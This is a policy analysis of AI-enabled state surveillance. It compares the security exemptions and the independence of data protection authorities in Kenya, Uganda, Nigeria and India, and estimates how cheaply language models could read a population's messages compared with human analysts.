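# AI-enabled state surveillance where data protection authorities lack independence

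## Data protection authorities, security exemptions and hybrid regimes

Many states that conduct surveillance through their police, armies, intelligence services and other agencies also have a data protection law, which limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, and a data protection authority, which enforces that law, including against other public bodies. The authority can be one of the few institutions with a right to inspect police databases. In many countries it has no such right, or is afraid to use it, because the law exempts the security services or because the authority answers to the government it is supposed to check. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this lack of oversight matter more, because software can now match faces and read messages in quantities that no police force has the staff to handle. A country without effective oversight of its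 own depends on checks elsewhere, including the companies that supply the AI.

### What the law requires and what an authority can do

Data protection laws share a common core, which the African Union's Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, also contains (Dube, 2026, *International Privacy Day 2026*). Anyone who handles personal data must do so lawfully, fairly and openly, with informed consent, and must keep the data secure. They may not use data collected for one purpose for an unrelated one, a rule called purpose limitation. A 2019 declaration by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's human rights body, adds that organisations should collect no more data than they need, and that people may see the data about themselves, correct it, object to its use or have it erased.

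Consent does little to restrain the police, who do not ask marchers' permission before filming a march. Purpose limitation restrains them, provided somebody can check whether they observe it. For example, the state takes an identity card photograph to prove who the holder is, so police need a separate legal ground to compare it with faces in a crowd.

The authority investigates by demanding records, questioning officials and inspecting systems. It can then order an organisation to change or stop what it is doing, and under many laws it can impose a fine. Some authorities can also open a case without a complaint. The researcher Grace Mutung'u said Nigeria's can, at a forum that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported on. This power is important because people under secret surveillance do not know that they have anything to complain about.

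Data protection authorities need a way to enforce their orders. In August 2023 Kenya's authority told the company running Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that gathered biometric data, to stop collecting it. According to the digital rights group Access Now, the company ignored the order and then justified this by saying that the regulator had not answered its request to resume. Enforcing an order against a police force is harder than enforcing one against a foreign start-up, because a fine on the police moves money from one public account to another and the police chief may see the minister every week.

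Yet data protection authorities most need to be able to stand up to the state, because people can turn down a cryptocurrency but not an identity card or a tax record, and no company can arrest them on the strength of what it finds. The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law the Council of Europe summarises in its guidance on AI in policing, prefers that judges supervise secret surveillance, because it considers that surveillance meant to protect democracy can destroy it. It accepts another kind of body only if that body is independent of the agencies doing the surveillance and has the powers for "effective and continuous control". Judicial supervision does not satisfy the Court if the judge endorses whatever the security service puts forward without checking the facts. The 2019 African declaration similarly allows only narrowly targeted surveillance, with judicial approval and independent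 oversight.

### The parts of independence

A data protection authority is independent if it takes no instructions from the government, and if the government cannot control its appointments, its budget or its continued existence. An authority can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

A data protection authority's independence depends heavily on where it sits in government. An office inside a ministry answers to a minister. Access Now reviewed Africa's authorities and judged most of them "not substantially independent", mainly because they often sit inside ministries and lack the money for thorough investigations. An authority with its own statute is safer, but a governing party with a firm majority can abolish it, as happened in Georgia.

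A commissioner chosen by the president alone may still resist political pressure, but has little room to do so if the president can dismiss them without giving a reason. A government can also limit oversight through the authority's budget. It does not need to forbid an inspection of the police if the finance ministry has left the authority without the money to employ an inspector who understands face recognition software.

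An authority can be independent and still lack necessary powers, such as the right to enter a police building. The same test should cover both, because the European Court asks for independence and sufficient powers together, and an authority with only one of them cannot examine much.

An authority's formal structure does not fully determine how it will behave. Mutung'u thought that African authorities on the whole try to be as independent of the executive as they can, and that they have done fairly well at putting the laws into practice. But the examples people usually cite, including the Worldcoin order, concern private companies. A better measure of independence is how an authority has handled complaints against ministries or police forces.

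### How an exemption differs from a weak authority

A security exemption is a clause that frees police, military or intelligence bodies from some or all of the data protection law. Such clauses are normal. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, permits exceptions for national security, public safety and criminal investigation, but they must be necessary and proportionate, and data processing for national security must remain open to independent and effective review.

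Problems begin when a legislature copies the exception without its conditions. Bridget Andere of Access Now told the same forum that most exemptions in her region are security exemptions, and that they are vague about when, how and to whom they apply. She cited a 2020 Kenyan amendment that lets the security services take personal data from any phone or computer.

A security exemption removes the rule itself, while a weak data protection authority leaves the rule in place with no one to enforce it, so a court, a journalist or a later government can still point to the breach. Parliament can narrow an exemption by amending a clause, but making a weak authority effective takes money, staff and several years in which it is not punished for its decisions. The person under surveillance may not be able to tell the difference.

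A student joins a march against a new tax. The police run their footage through face recognition software, which identifies her by comparing her face with photographs in the national identity card register. A week later an officer visits her parents, and she complains to the data protection authority.

Suppose the law covers the police in full, but the interior minister appoints the commissioner and can dismiss him. The search clearly raises a question of purpose limitation. The commissioner writes to the police, gets a one-line assurance that they acted lawfully, and closes the file. Suppose instead that the commissioner is fearless and has a fixed term and a good budget, but the law exempts any use of data for national security and lets the police decide what that covers. The police declare the march a matter of national security, so the commissioner has no jurisdiction and closes the file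 without questioning them. Either way, nobody outside the force learns how many marchers the police identified, how many of the matches were wrong, or how long the names will stay on record.

Anyone assessing a country has to look at both the independence of its data protection authority and the breadth of the exemptions in its law, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other.

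### Hybrid regimes

A hybrid regime holds contested elections, but its government weakens the courts, media and opposition. The failures just described cause much of their harm in these states. In a secure democracy, a court or newspaper may catch what the data protection authority misses, and in a closed dictatorship, few people expect the authority to matter. A hybrid regime often has a data protection law and an authority with a website, along with lawyers and reporters who can still expose misuse at some risk to themselves.

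In his 2022 essay *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein put 67 countries into a similar group, which he called swing states, and counted 44 that already had AI surveillance tools. The count is now old, and it covers only whether countries had the tools. Feldstein noted that in many cases there was little information about how governments were using them.

Which countries count as hybrid regimes depends on the index. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, scores 167 countries out of ten and sorts them into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian states. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project whose institute is at the University of Gothenburg, has no hybrid class. Its nearest equivalent is the electoral autocracy, where several parties compete for power but freedom of expression, freedom of association or the fairness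 of the vote falls short. The table gives the 2025 classes for six countries that come up repeatedly in the literature on surveillance. The V-Dem classes come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The EIU classes come from the full country table in EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025), and none of the six is on the list of countries that changed class in *Democracy Index 2025* (2026).

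| Country | EIU, 2025 | V-Dem (Nord and colleagues), 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Hybrid regime | Electoral autocracy |
| Kenya | Hybrid regime | Electoral democracy, near the threshold |
| Uganda | Hybrid regime | Electoral autocracy |
| Nigeria | Hybrid regime | Electoral democracy, near the threshold |
| Serbia | Flawed democracy | Electoral autocracy |
| India | Flawed democracy | Electoral autocracy |

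V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) roughly agree only on Georgia and Uganda. V-Dem rates Kenya and Nigeria higher than the EIU does, and Serbia and India lower. They disagree about the elections themselves, so the gap is not explained by the EIU's averaging of five categories, two of which, political participation and political culture, can raise the score of a country with poor elections. For elections alone, the EIU gave Kenya 3.50 out of ten in 2024, against 7.83 for Serbia and 8.67 for India, whereas V-Dem's classes, which depend largely on whether elections are free and fair, place Kenya above both.

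Some of the classifications are also uncertain. Democracy Without Borders noted that Nigeria rose from electoral autocracy to electoral democracy only in the 2025 data, and V-Dem's margin of error allows either class for both Nigeria and Kenya. Four of V-Dem's principal investigators, in a commentary printed with the report, call the cut-off points between classes arbitrary because they divide a continuous scale. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index adds a third unfavourable assessment of Serbia. As quoted in European Western Balkans' *BTI 2026 Report* (2026), it describes a president and party in effective control of government, parliament and the judiciary, and lists surveillance among the pressures on civil society and independent media. Georgia is the clearest case of change. Its EIU score fell from 4.70 to 4.36 in a year, as the governing party prosecuted opposition leaders and sought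 to ban or restrict their parties.

Each of the six falls in the middle range of at least one index, which is a good reason to examine them, but readers cannot determine from such a label whether a given commissioner may inspect a particular police database.

### Collecting, identifying, analysing

In surveillance, an agency collects data, identifies the people in it, and analyses it. AI plays a different role at each stage.

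Collection is the stage of surveillance that needs AI least. Cameras record, telephone companies log calls, and clerks can fill a state's identity register without it. AI affects collection indirectly, because an agency has more reason to keep a year of street footage once software can search it.

Identification means attaching a name to a face, a voice or a device, and AI is central to it. Face recognition software turns each face into a template, a numerical description that a computer can compare with others. Police can run the software live, to flag people on a watchlist, or afterwards on recordings. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that live use creates a greater need for safeguards. It also warned that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful activity because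 they expect to be watched or punished.

In the analysis stage, an agency uses the data it holds to work out who organises, who talks to whom and who has changed their habits. Feldstein described software that classifies information, flags anomalies, tries to predict events and monitors millions of online posts. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have since considerably expanded what software can do at this stage, because they can read, translate and summarise ordinary text and answer questions about it. Much of this work no longer requires a trained analyst who knows the language.

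One stage of surveillance does not automatically lead to the next. Feldstein found that AI surveillance had disappointed many of the governments that bought it, and suggested that this might be because they lacked capacity and expertise and their systems could not exchange data. A city may collect footage from thousands of cameras but be able to do little else with it, because it has no usable set of photographs for comparison.

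### Who supplies the AI

A surveillance vendor is a company that sells purpose-built monitoring products, such as face recognition, spyware (software secretly installed on a phone to read its contents and track its user) or tools that copy the contents of a seized phone. Examples of these products include Huawei's camera network in Belgrade and the $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic that Pakistan bought from the Canadian firm Sandvine. A vendor knows what the customer wants the product for. It can influence the customer through the contract, and afterwards through repairs, updates and licences.

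A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and offers access to it or releases it. Its customers mostly write software, letters and homework, and a police analyst sorting intercepted messages looks at first like any other user processing text. The provider sets a usage policy that states what customers may do with its models. When a model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider receives every request, so it can in principle notice a forbidden use, refuse it or close the account.

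A specialised vendor may build its product on another company's general-purpose model, in which case the model provider sees the vendor's requests but may never learn which police force they serve. Large technology firms can also fill different roles in the same country. In Saudi Arabia, according to Feldstein, Google and Microsoft ran cloud servers while the Japanese firm NEC supplied face recognition cameras. General-purpose models are most useful for analysis, and specialised vendors still dominate collection and identification, so a model provider's refusal can affect only part of a police force's work.

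A developer has less control over how its model is used when the model is open-weight. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on their own machines. Alibaba's Qwen models are a well-known example. An interior ministry that has downloaded one needs no account and sends no requests to Alibaba. Any licence terms still apply, but Alibaba cannot see whether the ministry is complying with them.

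## How the laws exempt security agencies and who controls the authority

A country's data protection law should constrain a police force that buys face recognition software before the supplier's scruples do. How much the law requires of the police depends on a few clauses. Four laws make a useful comparison because their legislatures designed these clauses differently: Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019), Uganda's *Data Protection and Privacy Act* (2019), Nigeria's Data Protection Act (2023) and India's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*. Kenya's official law publisher lists a revision of December 2022 as the latest version, and the Uganda Legal Information Institute lists a consolidation of December 2023. India is bringing its Act into force in stages ending in May 2027.

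All four Acts declare the authority independent. Such a declaration costs a legislature nothing, and other clauses often weaken it.

| | Kenya | Uganda | Nigeria | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What security work escapes | The whole Act, except four principles | Consent, purpose limitation, limits on retention, some notices | Most duties on those who handle data, but not the core principles | Everything, for bodies the government names; nearly everything, for investigating any offence |
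| Who decides that it applies | A regulation covers army, intelligence and police; the ICT minister certifies others | Nobody named | Nobody named | Central government, for the bodies it names |
| Who appoints the head | President, from three shortlisted names, with the National Assembly's approval | Not stated | President, on the minister's recommendation | Central government |
| Term | Six years, once | Not stated | Five years, renewable once | Two years, renewable |
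| Who can remove the head | Public Service Commission investigates on listed grounds and advises the minister | Not stated | President, on the minister's recommendation | Central government, on listed grounds, after a hearing |
| Who controls the money | National Assembly; estimates pass through the minister | Not stated | Start-up grant from the National Assembly, then levies, fees and fines | No funding clause |

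### What the exemptions cover

Section 51 of Kenya's Data Protection Act exempts processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest". Under that wording, a court could ask whether the police needed a particular search. Regulation 54 of the *Data Protection (General) Regulations* leaves less room for that question, because it treats any processing by a national security organ "in furtherance of their mandate" as processing for national security. Kenya's constitution lists the police as such an organ, alongside the defence forces and the intelligence service. A regulation cannot override an Act, so a lawyer may still argue that necessity is a separate test.

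The same regulation requires anyone who processes data for national security "and wishes to be exempt" to apply to the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for a certificate. The requirement begins "Despite subregulation (1)", so it may bind the police too, or only others, such as a telephone company that helps them. Either way, the minister decides on applications, and the regulation does not require certificates to expire or be published.

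A Kenyan agency that cannot claim national security can claim public interest instead. The regulations extend that ground, without requiring a certificate, to "appropriate action in relation to suspected unlawful activity", which would seem to cover almost any police search. Section 51 still holds exempt work to the principles of lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality, and security, but not to purpose limitation.

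Indian law gives its agencies two exemptions. One frees anyone who processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute "any offence or contravention of any law" from almost every duty, and the people whose data is processed lose almost every right. The agency must still keep the data secure and is responsible for what its contractors do with it. The offence need not be serious, so the exemption covers even parking offences.

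Section 17(2)(a) goes further by letting the central government issue a notification that exempts any state body from the whole Act, on grounds that include security and public order. The central government's use of any data it receives from that body is also exempt. The law firm ELP, in *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026), points out that a notification needs no time limit, safeguards or restriction to particular categories, and that India's authority, the Data Protection Board, cannot hear complaints about an exempted body. But the government must publish each notification in the official gazette, so outsiders will be able to count them. Neither exemption is available yet, because section 17 takes effect in May 2027, along with the duties it exempts bodies from.

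Nigeria's exemption is partial. A "competent authority" that processes data to investigate crime, or as necessary for national security, is exempt from most of the duties in one part of the Act. It need not tell people what it collects, assess the impact of a risky project beforehand, or follow the special rules for sensitive data such as biometrics and political opinions. The definition of a competent authority covers every arm of the Nigerian state and any foreign government.

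But the core principles still apply, including purpose limitation, and Nigeria is the only one of the four countries to keep that rule for police and intelligence work. In the earlier example, police identified a student at a march by searching the identity card register. In Nigeria the police would have to show that the search was compatible with the state's reason for taking her photograph, given how it was collected, how the search affected her and what safeguards applied. She could arguably also ask the police for a copy of her file, because the exemption covers duties in Part V of the Act and the right of access is in Part VI. Police lawyers would answer that one paragraph of the exemption refers to "obligations and rights" together, which suggests that the legislature meant to lift both. The drafting is loose enough to support either side. For example, the same clause preserves section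 40, on data breaches, although that section is not in Part V and did not need to be preserved.

Uganda's data protection Act has no general exemption for security agencies. It applies to every public body, but individual clauses make exceptions for national security and crime. Under these exceptions, agencies may collect data without consent, obtain it from third parties without telling the person, and keep it indefinitely. Reusing data counts as compatible with the original purpose if it is necessary for national security or for investigating an offence, so people cannot object to such reuse because their data was collected for something else.

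Section 9 of Uganda's data protection law prohibits the collection of data on political opinions, with exceptions for employers' legal duties, for consent and for associations handling their own members' data. Read literally, it forbids the police to keep a file on anyone's politics without that person's consent. Neither this prohibition nor the right to see one's own data has a security exception. On paper, Ugandans have better grounds for a complaint against their intelligence services than Kenyans or Indians do, but they would have difficulty finding anyone independent to hear it.

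### Appointment, dismissal and money

Uganda's personal data protection office sits inside the National Information Technology Authority, a government agency, and reports to its board. The Act provides that the office "shall not be under the direction or control of any person or Authority", yet it defines "Authority" as the agency that houses the office. One section tells the office to receive and investigate complaints, while others direct complaints to the agency, which investigates and orders the remedy. Anyone who disagrees with the agency's decision, including a police force, may appeal to the minister for information technology. The Act does not set the director's term, the grounds for dismissal or the office's budget, and the letter of appointment sets the terms of the job. In spring 2026 the office published nine drafts for new rules, including amendment regulations, according to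 Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026). Regulations cannot move the office out of the agency because the Act put it there.

Kenya protects its commissioner best. The Public Service Commission, which handles recruitment to state posts, advertises the job, publishes the applicants' names and sends three of them to the president, who needs the National Assembly's approval to appoint one. The commissioner serves a single six-year term and so has no reappointment to seek. The office can start investigations on its own initiative and inspect public bodies, though it needs a court warrant to enter premises.

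In Kenya, the commissioner's independence is weakest in relation to the responsible minister, the Cabinet Secretary. The Public Service Commission investigates complaints against the commissioner and makes recommendations to the Cabinet Secretary, but the Act doesn't specify whether the Cabinet Secretary must follow them. The Cabinet Secretary also receives the office's budget estimates before the National Assembly does, and makes the regulations under the Act. A minister who cannot easily dismiss the commissioner can still use regulations to change what the commissioner has authority over, as happened with regulation 54.

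In Nigeria the president appoints the National Commissioner on the minister's recommendation. The Commissioner sits on the governing council, and the president can remove any council member, also on the minister's recommendation, if satisfied that keeping that person is not in the interest of the commission or the public. This power is close to dismissal at will. The Act has no separate clause on dismissing the Commissioner from the executive post.

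Four of the council's seven seats go to officials from the justice ministry, the communications ministry, the central bank and a law enforcement agency. Section 60 lets the minister issue directives on general policy, which the commission "shall comply with". This power is subject to the rest of the Act, including the clause on independence, so the minister probably could not order the commission to drop a particular case. But a general policy of not investigating the police might be allowed. The commission also could not search a police station alone, because its warrants require a law enforcement officer to accompany it.

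The funding rules for Nigeria's data protection commission protect its independence better than its appointment rules do. The National Assembly approves a start-up grant, paid in two instalments a year apart, and the commission afterwards keeps its levies, fees and fines. It therefore depends less on the treasury than the other three authorities do, but its income comes largely from the companies it regulates, and it earns nothing from investigating the army.

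India's central government appoints the Data Protection Board's chairperson and members for two years at a time, decides whether to reappoint them, can remove them after a hearing, and must approve staff before the Board hires them. The lawyer Faraz Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, adds that the government also forms the committee that recommends candidates. The Board cannot open a case on its own initiative and needs a complaint, a report of a data breach, a reference from a government or a court's direction. It would therefore rarely learn of secret surveillance.

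### Standards of independence

European judges have defined an authority's independence in the most detail. In 2010 the Court of Justice of the European Union found against Germany because regional governments could scrutinise the authorities that supervised private companies. It held that authorities must make decisions free from direct and indirect influence, and that the mere risk of political influence breached this requirement. In 2012 it found against Austria. The Austrian authority took no instructions in individual cases, but its staff came from the Federal Chancellery, a superior supervised its managing member, and it had to answer the Chancellor's questions at any time. In 2014 the Court found against Hungary, which had ended its commissioner's six-year term early by replacing the office with a new body. It held that a state may reorganise its authority but must let the commissioner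 finish the term.

In the Austrian case, the court accepted that an authority's budget may be part of a ministry's budget. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, now requires each authority to have a separate, public annual budget.

Two treaties also require data protection authorities to be independent, but in less detail. The Council of Europe's Convention 108+ requires authorities to act with complete independence and neither seek nor accept instructions. Its explanatory report lists factors to consider, including how members are appointed and removed and whether the authority hires its own staff. The African Union's Malabo Convention calls for an independent administrative authority, bars members of the government from sitting on it, forbids instructions from any other authority, and requires the state to give it the staff and money it needs.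 According to Tech Hive Advisory, three more states, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and Lesotho, ratified the Malabo Convention in early 2026.

The Luxembourg rulings do not bind any of the four governments, but they are a useful standard for comparison. Uganda's office would fail under the Austrian ruling alone, because it is part of a government agency and a minister hears the appeals. India's Board would have difficulty because of its staffing and two-year terms. Nigeria's ministerial directives are general, unlike the supervision in Germany, but an EU court concerned with indirect influence would be unlikely to overlook the power of removal. Kenya comes closest to passing, though the minister's role in dismissal leaves some doubt.

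### Counting independent authorities

In *How independent are African data protection authorities?*, Data Protection Africa, a project that tracks the continent's privacy laws, found that 16 of 36 countries had authorities "meaningfully independent in structure" as of June 2023. This means that the authorities neither sit inside another public body nor take instructions from one. The other 20 countries either failed this test or had laws too unclear to judge.

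The article gives the share as 46%, but 16 out of 36 is 44%. Its other percentages fit a base of 36, so the 46% is most likely a slip, perhaps left over from a count of 35 countries. The article also describes the 36 inconsistently, first as countries with a law in force, with three more at the draft stage, and later as countries with "either a law or a draft bill". Neither problem changes the finding that fewer than half passed, but the figure to quote is 44%.

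The project found that the state budget or a legislative body funded 24 of the 36 authorities, and that 22 could raise money from other sources. Eleven countries protected the authority's head from undue removal, eleven did not, and in fourteen the law was ambiguous.

The method is to read each law and mark each question yes, no or unclear. It takes little effort and is repeatable, but the results depend on the reader's judgment. Data Protection Africa's page for Nigeria, for example, marks the country's commission as free of instructions from other public bodies, which is hard to reconcile with section 60, which lets a minister issue binding directives. It also marks the commission as adequately protected against undue removal, although the president can remove council members in the public interest. A stricter reader would have marked both "no" or at least "unclear". If Nigeria is typical,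 the figure of 16 is somewhat high. Access Now's conclusion that most African authorities are not substantially independent also suggests this, though it gives no number.

The count is also more than three years old, and the institutions have changed since. Tech Hive Advisory reported that Chad's Senate recently adopted a bill to widen the remit of the country's data protection authority. The authority would oversee video surveillance, drones and AI systems, but it would also take on cybercrime and the protection of the "national information space". A yes-or-no survey of its powers would record an improvement, even though the last two duties would make it start to resemble the agencies it ought to inspect.

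In 2026 Niger dissolved its data protection authority and moved the functions to ministries, which now supervise a kind of work they also do themselves. Niger has been under military rule since the coup of July 2023, so it is a poor guide to what an elected government would do. But Niger had ratified the Malabo Convention, which requires an independent authority, and this did not prevent the dissolution. The authorities in Kenya, Uganda, Nigeria and India were created by ordinary Acts, so their parliaments could also abolish them by ordinary Act, as Georgia's parliament did with its own.

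### Democracies exempt national security too

Defenders of these laws can fairly point out that the EU makes similar exemptions. Its treaties leave national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state, so the GDPR does not cover the work of intelligence services. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A minister in Nairobi might ask why Kenya can't do without a data protection authority in this field if the EU can.

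The comparison with the EU fails for the police. EU police forces fall outside the GDPR because they have their own law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. It applies purpose limitation to them, requires impact assessments for risky projects and puts them under an independent authority. Kenya, by contrast, counts the police as a national security organ, and India exempts the investigation of any offence.

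The usual defence of exempting intelligence services from data protection authorities is that other institutions supervise them, and a good deal of evidence supports this. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law still applies when a state orders telephone companies to keep or hand over data, even if the state cites national security. General retention of such data requires a genuine and serious threat, a time limit, and review by a court or an independent body. In the same year Germany's constitutional court struck down the rules for the country's foreign intelligence service, and the legislature then created a new oversight council with judicial members. States also remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court requires independent supervision.

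However, the reply holds only if those institutions work. In Hungary, already an EU member, the justice minister rather than a judge authorised secret surveillance on national security grounds. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) that this violated the right to private life. The EU's exclusion left Hungarians with no recourse except a court case that took years.

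Where security agencies have a broad exemption, oversight depends on whether a body outside the agency can inspect its records. Kenya's High Court may be such a body. Tech Hive Advisory reports that in 2026 the court ruled that holding a person's fingerprints and criminal record for 20 years, over an alleged offence committed as a minor, violated the constitution. That person knew about the record, but a student under surveillance at a march would not. In India, a senior home ministry official rather than a judge authorises the interception of calls, and a committee of officials reviews the orders. The Supreme Court is the obvious remaining check.

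In February 2026, the activist Venkatesh Nayak challenged India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act in the Supreme Court. He argues that section 17 enables a "surveillance regime" without safeguards or review, and that the executive dominates the selection of the Data Protection Board, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026). His petition also challenges a rule that can bar a company from telling people that it has given their data to the government. A separate petition by the journalist Geeta Seshu makes the same complaint about the Board, according to SFLC.in's summary of *Geeta Seshu & Anr v. Union of India & Ors* (2026). The Court refused to suspend the Act and referred the matter to a larger bench. In October it asked the government to respond to another challenge and listed it with the pending cases for 17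 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

### The law on paper and the law in use

India also shows that a law can create an authority long before anyone is appointed to it. The sections that establish the Data Protection Board took effect on 13 November 2025. In May 2026 the ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members. Six months later all the posts were still vacant, as an official confirmed in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Siddiqui had described the Board in July as "fully operational", an easy mistake to make from the text of the Act. Courts have meanwhile been referring litigants to the Board, as the legal academic Raghvendra Kumar Chaudhary (2026) notes in *India's Data Protection Board*. A comparison based only on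 legal provisions would rate the Board on its term lengths and removal procedure, even though it has no members.

Uganda's data protection law covers public bodies in full, but its enforcement has been patchy. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, drew the same conclusion about the 2026 elections in *Uneven Enforcement of Data Protection Laws Puts Data Subjects' Rights at Risk* (2026). Two months after those elections, according to Tech Hive Advisory, the state bureau that supervises non-governmental organisations sent them all a circular reminding them to register with the data protection office and renew any expired certificates. The circular was lawful, because the Act requires everyone who processes personal data to register, including security agencies. It also gave the government another document to request from the organisations it dislikes.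 The statutes do not show whether the police and army have received similar reminders.

Tech Hive Advisory's list of recent enforcement in Kenya covers a microfinance bank that published a former employee's photograph, a fine for unlawful processing, and unwanted marketing messages. Nigeria's commission was investigating breaches at financial and government institutions, which is more than one would expect from a sceptical reading of section 60. Neither record includes an inspection of a police database. The exemptions may deter complaints, the authorities may avoid the subject, or an inspection may have happened without being announced.

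Some of the missing evidence should already exist. Kenya's Act requires the commissioner to report each year on "any impediments" to the Act's purpose, and the Cabinet Secretary must put the report before the National Assembly. If the police have refused the office access to their face recognition records, the commissioner is supposed to record the refusal in that report.

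## How AI lowers the cost of monitoring people

A shortage of staff has long limited surveillance, whatever the law allowed. A security service could record every call in a city, but it could not employ enough people to listen to them, so its officers chose a few targets and ignored everyone else. A broad security exemption or a timid data protection authority therefore did limited harm, because the police could use only a small part of what they held. AI software can now do much of the listening and reading. If it does so cheaply enough, an exemption that legally covers the whole population starts to affect everyone.

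### Analysts' time as the limit

States collect more data than they can read. The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes how censors in China reached this limit. Reviewers at government agencies and technology firms once checked posts by hand. They could not keep up as the number of internet users grew, reaching 1.05 billion by 2023, so platforms such as WeChat and Weibo adopted software that scans text, photos and video in real time.

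Older software helped analysts only a little, because a keyword search does not show what the writer meant. "See you at the square" may refer to a protest or a date. Somebody had to read the message in context, and people who could do that were scarce. Language models now do this reading, imperfectly but at a tiny price per message. An agency can therefore process everybody's messages and pick targets from the results, instead of having to choose targets before it starts reading.

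The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* that computers and networks made mass surveillance possible, and that AI does the same for mass spying, which means learning what people say and do as well as where they go. Officers can now ask an AI system questions about video footage in plain language. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Jay Stanley (2025) asks readers to imagine several police officers on every block, watching around the clock and noting what everyone wears. No government could pay for that many officers, but it may be able to pay for software that does something similar.

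*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) names four features of AI that strengthen a state's hold over its citizens. AI takes in data on whole populations, reaches conclusions by steps that outsiders cannot inspect, predicts what people will do, and works in real time. Large-scale intake and speed save analysts' time, while opacity and prediction do more damage to oversight. One of the paper's examples is SyRI, a Dutch system that scored people for the risk of welfare fraud. The paper reports that parliamentarians learned of such secret scoring only after leaks, and that discriminatory features went undetected for years. The Netherlands had working courts and an independent data protection authority at the time.

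*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a position paper, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance but gives no cost figures. Readers can roughly check this claim against published prices. The paper takes no position on whether AI has been a central cause of the international turn towards authoritarian politics.

### Pricing a million people's messages

If a million people each send 50 messages a day, and each message is 30 tokens long, they produce 1.5 billion tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word, and model providers charge by the token. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, a small model, so running all of those messages through it would cost $150 a day, or about $55,000 a year.

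The actual cost would be somewhat higher, because the model also has to process instructions and write an answer. If the software handles each person's day as one batch, with 500 tokens of instructions and a 50-token verdict, the total comes to 2 billion input tokens and 50 million output tokens, which would raise the cost to $225 a day. A model that reasoned for another 500 tokens about each person would roughly double that.

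A clerk who needs five seconds per message gets through 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so 50 million messages a day would take about 8,700 clerks. At $10 a day each, a low wage even in Kampala, they would cost $87,000 a day. The table compares this with the cost of several models, using OpenAI's September price for Luna and November prices for its larger models, and the off-peak price in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

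| Who reads | Price per million tokens (in / out) | Messages alone, per day | With instructions and verdicts, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $150 | $225 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.22 / $0.66 | $330 | $473 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| 8,700 clerks at $10 a day | – | $87,000 | $87,000 |

Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which is far more capable than sorting text messages requires, costs about a fifth as much as the clerks, and Luna costs less than 0.3% as much.

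These sums leave out the cost of getting the messages. A ministry can often obtain ordinary text messages from the telephone company and can collect public posts itself, but it cannot read an end-to-end encrypted chat without getting into a participant's phone. The sums also apply only to a ministry that buys access to a model from a provider. A ministry that ran an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4-Flash itself would have to buy hardware and hire people to maintain it, so the developer's price is only a rough guide to what that would cost.

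Monitoring speech costs much more than monitoring text. OpenAI's September list put transcription at $0.0045 a minute. If the same million people each spend ten minutes a day on the phone, transcribing their calls costs $45,000 a day, 300 times the price of putting their messages through Luna. Listening to the calls instead would take nearly 21,000 workers, costing about $208,000 a day at a daily wage of $10. Software is still cheaper, but only by a factor of about five, so a poor country with low wages might reasonably keep using people for the most important calls.

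The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that analysing one frame every ten seconds from 100 million cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year at $0.10 per million tokens, according to *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), a summary of his argument. That is about $315 per camera, so a city with 10,000 cameras would pay a little over $3 million a year. Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year. One frame every ten seconds would show a crowd gathering but miss many of the faces passing through it.

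### Why cheaper monitoring can lead to more repression

Cheap monitoring could in principle leave repression unchanged and simply save the government money. Two models from political science suggest otherwise.

Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a contest between a government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, which means finding, tracking and disrupting opponents before they can organise. The group chooses how much effort to put into organising. New technology makes both repression and organising easier, since people can use their phones to arrange a march and the police can use the same phones to locate them.

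When the opposition works harder to organise, the government has more to gain from repression, but when the government represses more, the opposition has less to gain from organising. Technology that helps the government therefore increases repression directly, while technology that helps the opposition increases it indirectly, by giving the government more to fear. Organising may increase or decrease. Dragu and Lupu find that innovation increases preventive repression and makes the government more likely to stop its opponents before they can mobilise. They add that such a country may look more peaceful, because police violence against protesters falls when people don't protest.

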